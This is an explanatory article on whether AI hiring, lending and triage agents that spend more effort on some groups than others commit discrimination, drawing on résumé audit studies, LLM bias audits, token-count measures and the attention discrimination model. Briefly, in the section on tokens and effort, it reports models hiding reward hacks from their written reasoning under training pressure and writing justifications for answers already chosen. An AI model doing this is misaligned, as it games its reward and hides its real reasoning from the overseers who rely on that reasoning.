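# Unequal deliberation by AI decision-makers as a form of discriminatory treatment

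## The question and the ideas it rests on

Unequal deliberation occurs when a decision-maker puts more work, or more careful work, into some people's cases than others because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Deliberation here covers everything between receiving a case and deciding it, including both gathering information (investigation) and thinking it over (reasoning). "Unequal deliberation" is a descriptive phrase, not an established category in law or computer science. The issue has become practical because employers, lenders and hospitals can now give cases to software that decides how far to look into each one.

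Suppose a company uses such a system to screen job applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and the names on the résumés signal each applicant's group. The system advances 30 applicants from each group. It opens the references and work samples before deciding on applicants in the first group, but decides on those in the second from the first page of the résumé alone. Suppose also that the name causes this difference, so that putting a second-group name on a first-group file makes the system stop at page one.

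An auditor who checks the final decisions will find nothing wrong. The usual measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and here it is 30% for both groups. New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), in its rule on automated hiring tools, requires a bias audit to calculate the selection rate for each race and sex category and divide it by the rate of the most selected category. The result, called the impact ratio, is exactly 1 here, well above the 80% or lower that the federal rule of thumb treats as a warning sign. None of these figures take into account the references that the system never opened.

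Error rates might reveal some of the unequal deliberation. An error rate is the share of people the decision-maker judges wrongly, such as the share of good applicants it rejects. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 30 of whom would do the job well, and the system advances 30 from each group. If 25 of those advanced from the first group would do the job well, but only 15 of those from the second, the system has rejected 5 good applicants in one group and 15 in the other, with identical selection rates. But calculating these error rates requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have done, and employers rarely find out. It is also possible that the first page of a file holds nearly everything worth knowing. Then the error rates match too, and the only remaining difference is in how the system handled the files.

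### What an AI agent does before it decides

The system in this example is an AI agent, which runs on a language model and takes several steps before it acts or decides. The model receives the job description and part of the application, and writes out some reasoning. It then either gives a verdict or issues a command, for example to open an attachment, search for a former employer or send a referee a question. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model stops.

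An AI decision-maker must choose when to stop deliberating in each case, and nothing guarantees that it will stop at the same point for everyone. A conventional scoring program has no such choice because it runs the same calculation on the same fields for each applicant.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that already screen applicants, recommend credit and triage patients. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, who study hiring algorithms in real use, note that developers are building new hiring tools with language models and agents, and that much of the technology's impact remains unclear. There is little direct evidence on whether agents examine some groups more closely than others. Most studies measure either people or the final answers of language models, so conclusions about agents often rely on analogy.

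### Kinds of discrimination

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, that the law forbids employers and certain others to base decisions on. The list depends on the statute and the country.

Economists sort discrimination by its source. Taste-based discrimination comes from prejudice. An employer, or the employer's customers or staff, would rather not deal with members of a group. Employers act on that preference even to their own disadvantage, for instance by passing over a better worker.

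Statistical discrimination can occur without dislike of a group. An employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is uses the applicant's group as a stand-in for that information, or trusts the same credential less when it comes from a member of one group.

In their simple versions, both theories take the employer's information as given and describe what the employer does with it. In a later theory, attention takes effort, and the employer also chooses how much to find out.

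American law draws a different main distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) briefly defines both. Disparate treatment is intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another prohibited ground. An agent that reads less when it sees a certain name naturally fits this category, though whether the law covers the process of deciding as well as the decision is a separate question.

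Disparate impact is the disproportionate and unjustified harm that a seemingly neutral policy does to a group, regardless of intent. Its legal status is disputed. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the interpretation used by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, is unconstitutional.

### The résumé experiments

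Differences in selection rates alone cannot establish discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways the researcher does not see. To avoid this problem, researchers conducting an audit study prepare a matched set, copies of one application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the answers. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues state the premise in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions.

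The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They adapted real résumés from job websites and sorted them into two pools, with the stronger pool having somewhat more experience, fewer gaps, and extras such as a certificate or an honour. They sent most employers four résumés, two from each pool, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black name. They then waited for employers to call or e-mail.

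Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. At those rates, an applicant with a White name would have to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. The researchers estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience would. There was still a gap when Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They found that Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

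A secondary result matters most for deliberation. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names, an increase that chance could easily explain. Bertrand and Mullainathan pointed out that the standard theories do not easily explain this difference. A prejudiced employer loses more by rejecting a strong applicant than a weak one, so good credentials should shrink the gap. An employer who uses race as a stand-in for unseen skill should learn more from a Black applicant's credentials, and reward them more. Models in which employers find the same credential less informative for Black applicants do predict a smaller reward, but the résumés listed the same credentials under both sets of names, and many were easy to verify.

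They therefore suggested a simpler explanation, that employers with piles of résumés use shortcuts, and that one shortcut would be to "read no further" on seeing a Black name. Those applicants would then get no reward for the skills on their résumés, because employers would not have read about them.

The whole subject started from this finding, which is fairly weak evidence. The experiment recorded phone calls and e-mails but could not record whether employers read the résumés. An employer who read every line and then discounted it would have produced the same pattern. The pattern is also less certain than the overall gap in callbacks. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that a difference this large between the two groups' gains from better résumés would arise by chance about one time in four. When the researchers ranked résumés by predicted callbacks instead of by their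 own judgement, applicants with Black names clearly benefited from better résumés, though less than applicants with White names.

Newer evidence suggests that credentials narrow callback gaps only in some jobs. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications for new graduates to 9,220 advertisements in 2016 and 2017. Two randomly assigned credentials, a sales internship and a set of programming and data skills, cut the callback gap between White men and everyone else by about four percentage points in jobs where employers screen against fixed criteria. The same credentials did not narrow the gap in jobs that leave more to the recruiter's judgement. This is consistent with the idea that discretion leaves room for uneven attention, although Braun and colleagues treat attention as only one of several possible mechanisms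 and did not observe it either.

### Audits of language models

Researchers have applied this design to AI almost unchanged. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the design to the 2004 experiment and says the move to language models "only changes the artifact being audited".

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) is one of the largest of these audits. It covers 29 models and 177 occupations that together account for nearly half of US employment. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés, given the requirements of a role and instructions to output "1" or "2". Unlike in a strict matched set, a block of text states each candidate's sex, race and disability status outright, and the two candidates in a pair also differ in their qualifications. A regression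 then separates the weight of sex, race and disability from the weight of education, experience, grades and skills.

Twenty of the models were instruction-tuned, meaning developers had trained them further to follow instructions and human norms. These models selected women 13% more often than comparable men, Black candidates 8% more often than comparable White candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than comparable candidates without a disability. Human employers behaved very differently in the earlier field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark. Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer, while women had a 4% advantage. The further training seems to cause most of the effect in models. Across ten comparisons of a tuned model with its untuned version, tuning multiplied the advantages of women and Black candidates about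 fivefold and more than doubled the disability penalty.

One closely related finding concerns résumés with no work history, which also hid the skills that would have appeared under it. On those résumés, the tuned models treated women and disabled candidates worse than they otherwise did. The regression estimates imply that women's advantage in the odds of selection fell from about 15% to about 10%, and the disability penalty rose from about 7% to about 11%. The estimate for Black candidates was in the same direction but too imprecise to support a conclusion. The researchers withheld the information in this experiment. One could infer that the same thing happens when an agent misses information because it stops reading at page one, but the study did not measure this.

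The design could not have measured how much work went into the choice. Both résumés were in the prompt in full, and the model had nothing to open, look up or ask. The experimenters had equalised the available information before the model produced a word, and afterwards they analysed which candidate it picked. Wang and colleagues did look inside some of the open models, but they were studying how a demographic label shifted the choice rather than how much work went into it.

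Other audits go further and remove the reasoning. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles with Black and White names and accepted only "yes" or "no" as an answer. They switched off hidden reasoning in the models that allowed it. The one model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, and later models showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, with reasoning disabled where the provider allowed it. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. These choices are sensible if the aim is to measure the decision cleanly, but they mean that the most reassuring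 results on language models come from set-ups in which deliberation had little or no room to vary.

Recording more outputs does not fix this. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, collected a salary estimate, a list of recommended jobs and a written rationale for each of 29,808 résumé versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary estimate, by roughly 1 to 3%, partly because of gendered wording the researchers had added. But every model received the complete application. Studies of hiring software in real use also judge it by outcomes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that more than a quarter of Black job seekers' applications went to positions where the algorithm's results would trigger federal scrutiny. Morla and colleagues are an exception. Their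 benchmark varies how much a model can do before it decides, and they complain that the field still measures fairness "by grading text".

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that unequal deliberation wrongs people even when both groups advance at the same rate. On this view, the second group of applicants has a complaint however many of them advanced, because the company considered their applications less carefully than the first group's.

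Some philosophical accounts of discrimination give some support to this view. Moreau, in *A Question of Inequality*, argues that a complaint of wrongful discrimination is fundamentally a complaint about being treated as inferior to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls discrimination inherently comparative, and reads the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools as expressing the idea that the harm lies in the act of separating people by race. The strong form also requires the premises that attention is a kind of treatment and that giving someone less of it because of their race treats them as an inferior. A defender of the company will dispute these premises, since people do not normally have a claim on how many pages a stranger reads.

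The weak form is that unequal deliberation matters only as a cause or a sign of unequal decisions. It can be a cause because a decision-maker who reads less will usually make more mistakes. Even if two groups' acceptance totals match this month, they may differ in a later batch where the applicants' strengths are on page two. It can be a sign because an agent that lets an applicant's name determine how much it reads may well let the name affect other parts of the decision. Someone who holds the weak form will treat unequal effort as a reason to examine the outcomes, including error rates, more closely, and will have no further objection if the outcomes prove equal.

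In practice, the two forms usually lead to the same investigation. They differ when the agent left an applicant's work samples unopened because of her name but would have rejected her anyway after opening them. The company has wronged her under the strong form but not under the weak one.

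## What counts as deliberation in an AI agent

Anyone who suspects unequal deliberation needs to compare how an agent handled two people's cases. The system around the agent can log every step, which may make this easier than it would be with a human recruiter. But there are several kinds of steps, and the log doesn't show how much each one contributed to the decision.

### What a log shows for each kind of step

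The clearest evidence is the list of documents the agent opened. A good log records each file, the time it was opened, and the text passed to the model. In the earlier hiring example, it would show that the agent opened references for only one group. It would not show whether the model used them, since a model can receive a full reference and give the same answer it would have given without it. To check, an investigator has to remove the reference and see whether the answer changes over several reruns, because the same model can behave differently on identical input.

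Searches and other tool calls (commands to outside software, such as a request for a credit report) leave a similar record, but counting them can mislead. Suppose an agent searches for one applicant's name with her former employer, and another applicant's name with the word "arrest". The log contains one search for each, and only the wording shows that the agent was checking the first applicant's experience and looking for damaging information about the second.

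When an agent asks the applicant or a referee a question, the log records the question and the reply, but not how much work the reply took. A request for three years of payslips is one line in the log, but meeting it may take the applicant a weekend. The log also omits questions the agent could have asked but didn't, such as an invitation to explain a gap in employment. An investigator can find these only by looking at similar cases where the agent did ask.

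Reasoning tokens are the units of text, usually words or parts of words, that a model writes while working towards an answer. Companies that sell access to models usually report a token count, but it can be crude, and the text may be unavailable. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, collected counts from several models. OpenAI reported o3-mini's counts only in multiples of 64, so true counts of 64 and 65 would have appeared as 64 and 128. It also did not reveal the model's reasoning. The count for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included the answer as well as the reasoning.

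A person or a program also chooses which model handles a case and how much reasoning it may do, often called its thinking budget. A company might use a cheap model by default and have software send only the cases that look hard to a more capable one. If that software receives people's names, it can introduce unequal deliberation before the agent starts, and the agent's log will not contain the reason.

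The choice of reasoning budget can substantially change an agent's decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) tested models on cases of patients in pain and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on. The open model gpt-oss 120B offered one 8 points less often at high effort than at low effort. On a second set of cases, some smaller models changed in other directions. The setting changed how often models offered opioids overall more than it changed any difference between groups of patients. The one notable change in a group difference, involving DeepSeek's opioid offers to Black women, narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. An audit that uses the same setting for every patient could therefore find little bias in a model, even though a hospital would treat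 two groups differently if it used the high setting for one and the low setting for the other.

An agent can also refer a case to a human. The agent's log records the referral and perhaps a reason, but the human's review is often recorded in another system or not at all. The reviewer may spend an hour on the file or approve the agent's suggestion after five seconds. Referral can therefore lower the agent's measured effort while raising the total effort spent on the case.

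Measures of deliberation, such as documents opened and tokens written, cannot sensibly be added into a single total. If an agent opens two fewer documents for one applicant than for another but writes 500 more tokens, it is unclear which applicant received more work. The agent may have used the extra tokens to guess what was in the documents it didn't open.

### What the token counts in Lee and Lai's test measured

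Reasoning tokens are still a tempting measure of deliberation because they give one number per case for almost any model. Lee and Lai used them to build a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and faces by pressing keys. People usually respond more slowly when the same key stands for two categories that go against a familiar association, such as women and careers. Psychologists treat the delay as a sign of the association's strength, though they dispute how it relates to a person's attitudes.

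The researchers replaced response times with token counts. In one of their ten tests, the prompt lists eight men's names, eight women's names, and words related to career and family. The researchers instruct the model to sort men under career and women under family, or the reverse, and give it a single name, such as "Steve", to categorize. Each prompt repeats all the lists because the model has no memory of earlier requests. The researchers tested every name on each model with 20 different prompt wordings, then compared the average number of tokens used under the two instructions. Three tests concerned race, three gender, one age, and one mental and physical illness. The other two did not involve people; one used flowers and insects, and the other used musical instruments and weapons.

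The average token counts in three of the tests were as follows, with the familiar pairing first and the reversed pairing second.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 64, 126 | 196, 259 | 106, 194 | 238, 441 | 232, 253 |
| White and Black names, pleasant and unpleasant | 330, 522 | 222, 230 | 140, 149 | 295, 317 | 386, 339 |
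| Men and women, career and family | 70, 99 | 177, 209 | 94, 108 | 175, 181 | 280, 213 |

Four of the five models used more tokens on the reversed pairing in most of the tests. The effect was largest in o3-mini, which used 53% more on average, while many of the differences in the other models were small. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens on the reversed pairing for flowers, instruments and age, but fewer in the remaining seven tests, including all six on race and gender.

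Lee and Lai think Claude's safety training is the likely reason for the reversal. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of those refusals came when the instruction was to follow the stereotype. In its reasoning, Claude also dwelt on whether the task had to do with bias, which the other models rarely did. But the explanation doesn't fit the results very well. The main comparison leaves out refusals, so they cannot directly explain the reversal. Claude also mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials almost three times as often when the pairing went against the stereotype, and on race and gender those were the pairings where it used fewer tokens. Lee and Lai leave the mechanism open.

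The models used extra tokens on pairings that contradict a stereotype. These results do not show that any model deliberates longer about one group than another, because every name appears under both instructions and the averages mix men with women and Black names with White ones. The results for flowers and insects suggest that the token count reflects conflict with any familiar association, social or not.

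If the pattern carried over to hiring, a model would spend longer on a woman applying to be a mechanic or a man applying to work in a nursery. It might also spend longer on a strong candidate from a group with an unfavourable stereotype, which is roughly the opposite of an employer who sees a Black name and stops reading. This is an analogy, because the models in this test sorted single words by an arbitrary rule and did not assess people or read their files.

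### Longer reasoning can be wasted

A longer chain of reasoning may also add nothing. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied why models keep reasoning after they have reached an answer. They argue that a model forms a quick guess when it reads the question, and keeps rechecking if its reasoning leads to a different answer. They call the guess an "internal bias", which here has nothing to do with social groups. In one of their examples, a model first guesses that "strawberry" has two r's, but its letter-by-letter count gives three, so it starts to doubt the count.

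To find a model's first guess, the researchers made it answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then compared those answers with the one it gave after reasoning normally. Across letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics, three models wrote 21 to 43% more on the half of the questions where the first guess and the final answer differed more.

Harder questions might cause both bad guesses and long reasoning, so the researchers also ran two experiments on one of the models. In the first, they deleted the question from the model's input as soon as its reasoning had produced an answer, so that rereading the question could not bring back the guess. This shortened the reasoning after that point by 31 to 53%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, so most of the lost text had been useless.

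In the second experiment, the researchers changed the model's guess by training it on statements of the answers to particular letter-counting questions. For comparison, they trained it on statements about other questions. In both comparisons, accuracy was lower when the reasoning was longer. Training on wrong answers lengthened the reasoning from 356 tokens to 455, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. Training on correct answers, for questions where the original guess had been far off, shortened the reasoning from 601 tokens to 412, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 76.6%.

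This may be connected to Lee and Lai's result, though neither study tested the link. A stereotype might act as a first guess, so that an applicant who contradicts it triggers repeated rechecking that doesn't help her. Dang and colleagues also limit their findings to tasks with definite answers, which many hiring decisions lack.

### Whether the model reasons at all

The amount of reasoning can still matter, and the best evidence comes from switching it on and off. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) gave models a word association test. In one version, the prompt lists words about careers and families in random order, and the model assigns each word one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia". The score is 1 if every career word goes to Ben and every family word to Julia, −1 if it is the other way round, and about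 0 if the model splits them evenly. The study tested fifteen stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, each 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but some of that drop may have other causes, because the test compared GPT-4.1 without reasoning to o3 with it. The score for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, going from 0.52 to 0.49. Meta's Llama 3.3 has no reasoning mode, so the researchers could only tell it to think step by step, and its score stayed at 0.46.

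Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that tend to appear alongside positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause", and no model's score changed significantly. They suggest that reasoning may let some models apply values that their developers trained into them, and those values cover race and sex but not the connotations of words like "cause".

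If that is right, an agent built on such a model would rely on stereotypes more for applicants it decides on immediately than for those it reasons about. How it divides its reasoning between groups would then affect how fairly it judges them. But this inference goes well beyond what a test on word lists can show. In the pain audit, which did involve decisions about people, more reasoning mostly did not change the differences between groups.

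### Tokens without effort, and effort without tokens

Token counts can also differ between groups even when the model puts in the same effort. The same content takes more tokens in some languages than in others because the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, often has single tokens for whole English words but only for fragments of words in less common languages. If a model reasons in the language of the applicant's file, the same reasoning may take many more tokens for an applicant who writes in Burmese than for one who writes in English.

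Names cause a similar problem within English. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) ran nearly half a million first names through 12 tokenizers and looked more closely at about 7,500 of the more common ones. Among these, 47% of the names associated with White people were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 18% of the names associated with Black people. The tokenizers split the other names into pieces, as when "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". A gap remained after the researchers controlled for the names' frequency and length.

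So a model that repeats the applicant's name ten times while it reasons will tend to write more tokens about Black applicants without giving them any more thought. Lee and Lai's comparison avoids this problem because the same names appear under both instructions, but a direct comparison of Black and White applicants would not. Splitting a name into several tokens may also have an effect of its own. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with similar split names from the same race and gender group, and found systematic differences in how strongly the models' internal states favoured words such as "excellent". They do not claim that the tokenizer alone causes this. Still, an investigator building a matched set would do well to choose names with equal token counts.

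Conversely, a factor can drive a decision without appearing in the written reasoning. Dang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models produced justifications for answers they had already selected. An agent could decide on the basis of a name and then write 300 words about qualifications. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about one small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. In that run, the share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

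Some reasoning may never become text. A TechCrunch story excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model makes limited use of a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. A model that relied heavily on this technique could generate the same number of tokens for two applicants but use very different amounts of computation.

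### A working definition

A difference in a log is therefore not enough. For a difference to count as unequal deliberation, three things should be true:

1. The effort that goes into the cases before the decision differs, in amount or in quality.
2. The signal of group membership causes the difference.
3. The difference changes what the decision-maker knows or weighs, or what the person has to bear.

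The first condition covers all the steps above, including the choice of model and referral to a human. It includes quality because comparing only the counts, which are equal, would miss the search for "arrest".

The second condition excludes differences that come from the files themselves, since an agent will spend longer on an application with twelve attachments than on one with two. The obvious test is to give the agent copies of the same application that differ only in the applicant's name, and to run each copy enough times to separate the effect of the name from the model's ordinary variation.

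The third condition excludes rounding, names split into fragments and pointless rechecking. The burdens on a person include extra questions, demands for documents and days of waiting. The condition can be met even when the decision stays the same. For example, an agent that leaves an applicant's references unopened because of her name has less information about her, whatever it decides. Whether that wrongs her is a separate, moral question.

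Suppose a lending agent writes 40% more reasoning tokens about a building firm when the owner has a woman's name than when the owner has a man's. It reads the same accounts in both versions, and repeated runs confirm that the name causes the difference. This meets the first two conditions, so whether the extra tokens count as deliberation depends on what the agent does with them. If it reaches "approve" and then redoes the same sums twice, the extra work is wasted and neither helps nor harms the owner. But if it considers whether she can manage a building site, it has weighed something about her that it did not weigh about a man, and this counts as deliberation even if it approves the loan on the same terms.

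Reading the text will not always show which of these happened, since the text may be incomplete. An investigator could use an idea from Dang and colleagues and interfere with the reasoning, for example by stopping it at the first verdict over many runs. If the text after that verdict sometimes changes the decision or the loan terms, it was more than repetition. If it never does, that is some evidence of waste, though the agent could still have weighed a doubt about her and dismissed it.

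Explanations are a second borderline case. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the length, sentiment and hedging of models' justifications varied with the demographic framing of a case, across five models and four domains. Suppose an agent rejects two identical applications, then writes one applicant a page of reasons and the other only two lines. The short letter may well be unfair, because it gives its recipient less to appeal against, but the agent wrote it after deciding, so it was not part of the deliberation. If the agent instead writes its justification before its verdict, the justification is part of the reasoning, because a language model's later words depend on its earlier ones. A shorter justification then counts as unequal deliberation if it leaves out something that the longer one took into account.

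## Attention discrimination: the model and its tests on people

Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some employers stop reading at a Black name, but they could not observe this. In *Attention Discrimination*, Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2016) theorized that reading takes effort, and that employers and landlords make the effort where they expect it to change a decision. They use the term "attention discrimination" for a resulting difference in how much information a decision-maker acquires about people from different groups. To measure it, they sent out applications containing web links and recorded who clicked.

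### The model

The simplest version of the model is in a working paper by Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014). An employer considers one applicant at a time, in four steps:

1. The employer learns the applicant's group, for example from the name, and already has a belief (a prior) about that group. The belief is that quality in the group follows a bell curve with mean m and variance s². Quality means whatever makes an applicant worth accepting, and it can include the employer's own liking or dislike for the group.
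2. The employer chooses how much attention to pay. Attention buys a signal y, which is the applicant's true quality plus a random error with variance e². More attention makes the error smaller but costs more.
3. The employer combines the belief and the signal into an estimate (the posterior mean): (1 − w) × m + w × y, where w = s² / (s² + e²).
4. The employer accepts the applicant if the estimate is above a threshold R. The threshold is the value of the alternative, such as keeping the job open for someone else.

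The weight w measures attention. When w is 0, the employer knows nothing about the individual and judges her entirely by her group. When w is 1, the employer knows her quality exactly and her group makes no difference. Older models of statistical discrimination also combine a group average with a signal about the individual, but they fix the signal's precision in advance. In this model, the employer chooses the precision and can choose a different level for each group.

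Information is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. An employer who would reject an applicant without reading her file gains from reading it only if she turns out to be above the hiring threshold. This is less likely the further her group's mean lies below the threshold, so the employer gives the most attention to groups with means close to it.

Proposition 1 of the working paper applies this to two groups with the same variance and the same cost of attention. One group, the disadvantaged one, has a lower mean. The result depends on where the threshold lies:

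- In a cherry-picking market, both means are below the threshold, so the employer rejects anyone it knows nothing more about. The disadvantaged group is further from the threshold and gets less attention.
- In a lemon-dropping market, both means are above the threshold, so the employer accepts by default. The disadvantaged group is now closer to the threshold and gets more attention.
- In a middle market, the threshold lies between the two means. Whichever group is closer to it gets more attention.

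In the first two markets, the acceptance gap is wider when the employer can choose how much to read than it would be if both groups got the attention that the favoured group gets. More attention raises a group's acceptance rate when the default is rejection and lowers it when the default is acceptance, and the disadvantaged group gets less attention in the first case and more in the second. In a middle market, the gap narrows if the disadvantaged group is the closer one and widens if it is not.

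### A worked example

Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the employer can either learn an applicant's quality exactly, at a cost of 0.12, or learn nothing. If the group's mean lies a distance d from the threshold, the information is worth φ(d) − d × (1 − Φ(d)), where φ(d) is the height of the standard bell curve at d and 1 − Φ(d) is the area under it beyond d. The information is worth 0.198 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.083 at a distance of 1, so the employer learns the applicant's quality at the shorter distance but not at the longer one.

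| Market and group | Group mean | Value of the information | Does the employer look? | Share above the threshold | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking, favoured | 0.5 below | 0.198 | Yes | 31% | 31% |
| Cherry-picking, disadvantaged | 1 below | 0.083 | No | 16% | 0% |
| Lemon-dropping, favoured | 1 above | 0.083 | No | 84% | 100% |
| Lemon-dropping, disadvantaged | 0.5 above | 0.198 | Yes | 69% | 69% |

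In the cherry-picking market, 16% of the disadvantaged group qualify, but the employer accepts none of them. If the employer looked into everyone, it would accept that 16% and 31% of the advantaged group, a gap of 15 points. Because it chooses whom to look into, the gap is 31 points, about twice as large.

The lemon-dropping market has the same gaps, but the mistakes affect different people. Everyone the employer rejects from the disadvantaged group is below the threshold. The treatment is still unfair, because the employer accepts the 16% of the favoured group who are also below it without checking them.

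The attention gap depends on the cost of information as well as on the employer's beliefs. The employer would look into both groups if the cost were below 0.083, and into neither if it were above 0.198. Attention differs only between these two values, so a slight increase in this cost can create a gap or remove one.

The employer in the example need not dislike anyone, but dislike would have the same effect. In the published version of the model, the employer first decides whether to invite an applicant and then learns more about those it invites. This version includes a separate term for distaste towards a group, and proofs in the online appendix show that more distaste changes attention in the same direction as lower expected quality. An attention gap that fits the model therefore does not show that the decision-maker is unprejudiced.

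### When the employer learns the group

According to Corollary 1 of the working paper, a member of the disadvantaged group in the first two markets does at least as well if the employer initially mistakes her for a member of the favoured group and learns her actual group only after choosing how much to read.

In the cherry-picking example, an employer who assumes that all applicants come from the favoured group will look into every one of them. It will find the 16% of the disadvantaged group who qualify and accept them even after learning their group, because it already knows their quality exactly. The disadvantaged group's acceptance rate rises from 0 to 16%. With a less precise signal, an applicant's group would still affect the final estimate of their quality, but the employer would at least have read their file.

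The order in which the employer receives information matters in this model because the first piece determines how much attention the employer gives the second. In the older models, order makes no difference because two pieces of information of fixed precision lead to the same estimate whichever comes first.

Revealing applicants' group late does not always help the disadvantaged group. Suppose that group's mean is 0.5 below the threshold and the favoured group's is 1 above it. An employer who knows from the start that applicants belong to the disadvantaged group examines them and accepts 31%. An employer who first assumes they belong to the favoured group sees no need to examine them, and rejects them all after learning their group. This case, which the corollary excludes, is relevant to proposals to hide names from a decision-maker for part of the process. The timing result also comes from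 the 2014 version. In the published article, the corollary with the same number is about how attention affects acceptance.

### Tracking landlords and employers

In the first experiment, run in 2009 and 2010, Bartoš and colleagues answered 1,800 advertisements for small flats in the Czech Republic, mostly in Prague. They used three invented names, one typical of the Czech majority (Jiří Hájek), one that sounds Vietnamese (Phan Quyet Nguyen) and one that sounds Roma (Gejza Horváth). When the e-mail gave only a name, landlords invited 78% of majority applicants and 41% of minority applicants to a viewing.

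In 762 of the e-mails, the signature included a link to the applicant's personal website. The website hid five facts (education, job, age, marital status and smoking habits) behind boxes that opened one at a time, so the researchers could see which facts each landlord looked at. Landlords opened the website for 41% of applicants with minority names and 33% of those with majority names, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They viewed an average of 1.75 facts about minority applicants and 1.29 about majority applicants. Landlords opened the website for 44% of applicants with the Roma name, clearly more than for majority applicants, but the 38% rate for the Vietnamese name could have differed from the majority rate by chance.

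Bartoš and colleagues treat rental housing as a lemon-dropping market, in which extra attention should hurt minority applicants. But their data look more like a middle market. When landlords saw only a name, they invited 41% of minority applicants and 78% of majority applicants, which suggests that many landlords placed minority applicants slightly below the threshold and majority applicants well above it. The model predicts that extra attention helps the minority in such a market, and adding a link to the applicant's website did raise the minority's invitation rate to 49%. The majority's rate fell to 72%, a change within the range of chance. The websites described non-smokers with steady incomes, so the experiment could not have shown how extra attention affects applicants whose details would put a landlord off.

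In the second experiment, the researchers used the same three names to apply for jobs in sales, customer service and administration. In 2012, they e-mailed 274 Czech employers a link to a résumé. These employers were far more selective, inviting 14% of majority applicants and 6% of minority applicants to an interview.

Employers opened the résumés of 63% of applicants with majority names, 47% with Vietnamese names and 66% with Roma names. The gap between majority and Vietnamese names was statistically significant, but the gap between majority names and both minorities combined was not (a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five). The Roma result doesn't fit the model well. Roma applicants received fewer invitations than majority applicants, so the model predicts that they would also receive less attention, which they did not. Among employers who opened the résumé,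 roughly 10 of 62 clicked for more detail on a majority applicant's qualifications, compared with 3 of 47 for a Vietnamese applicant's. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

The third experiment has the clearest results on hiring. In 2013, the researchers answered 745 German job advertisements under German or Turkish names. This time the résumé link led to a server error message, so they could measure how hard employers tried to get the résumé.

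| Employer's action | German names | Turkish names |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the link at least once | 81% | 75% |
| Average number of attempts to open the résumé | 2.81 | 2.14 |
| Wrote back to ask for the résumé | 31% | 19% |

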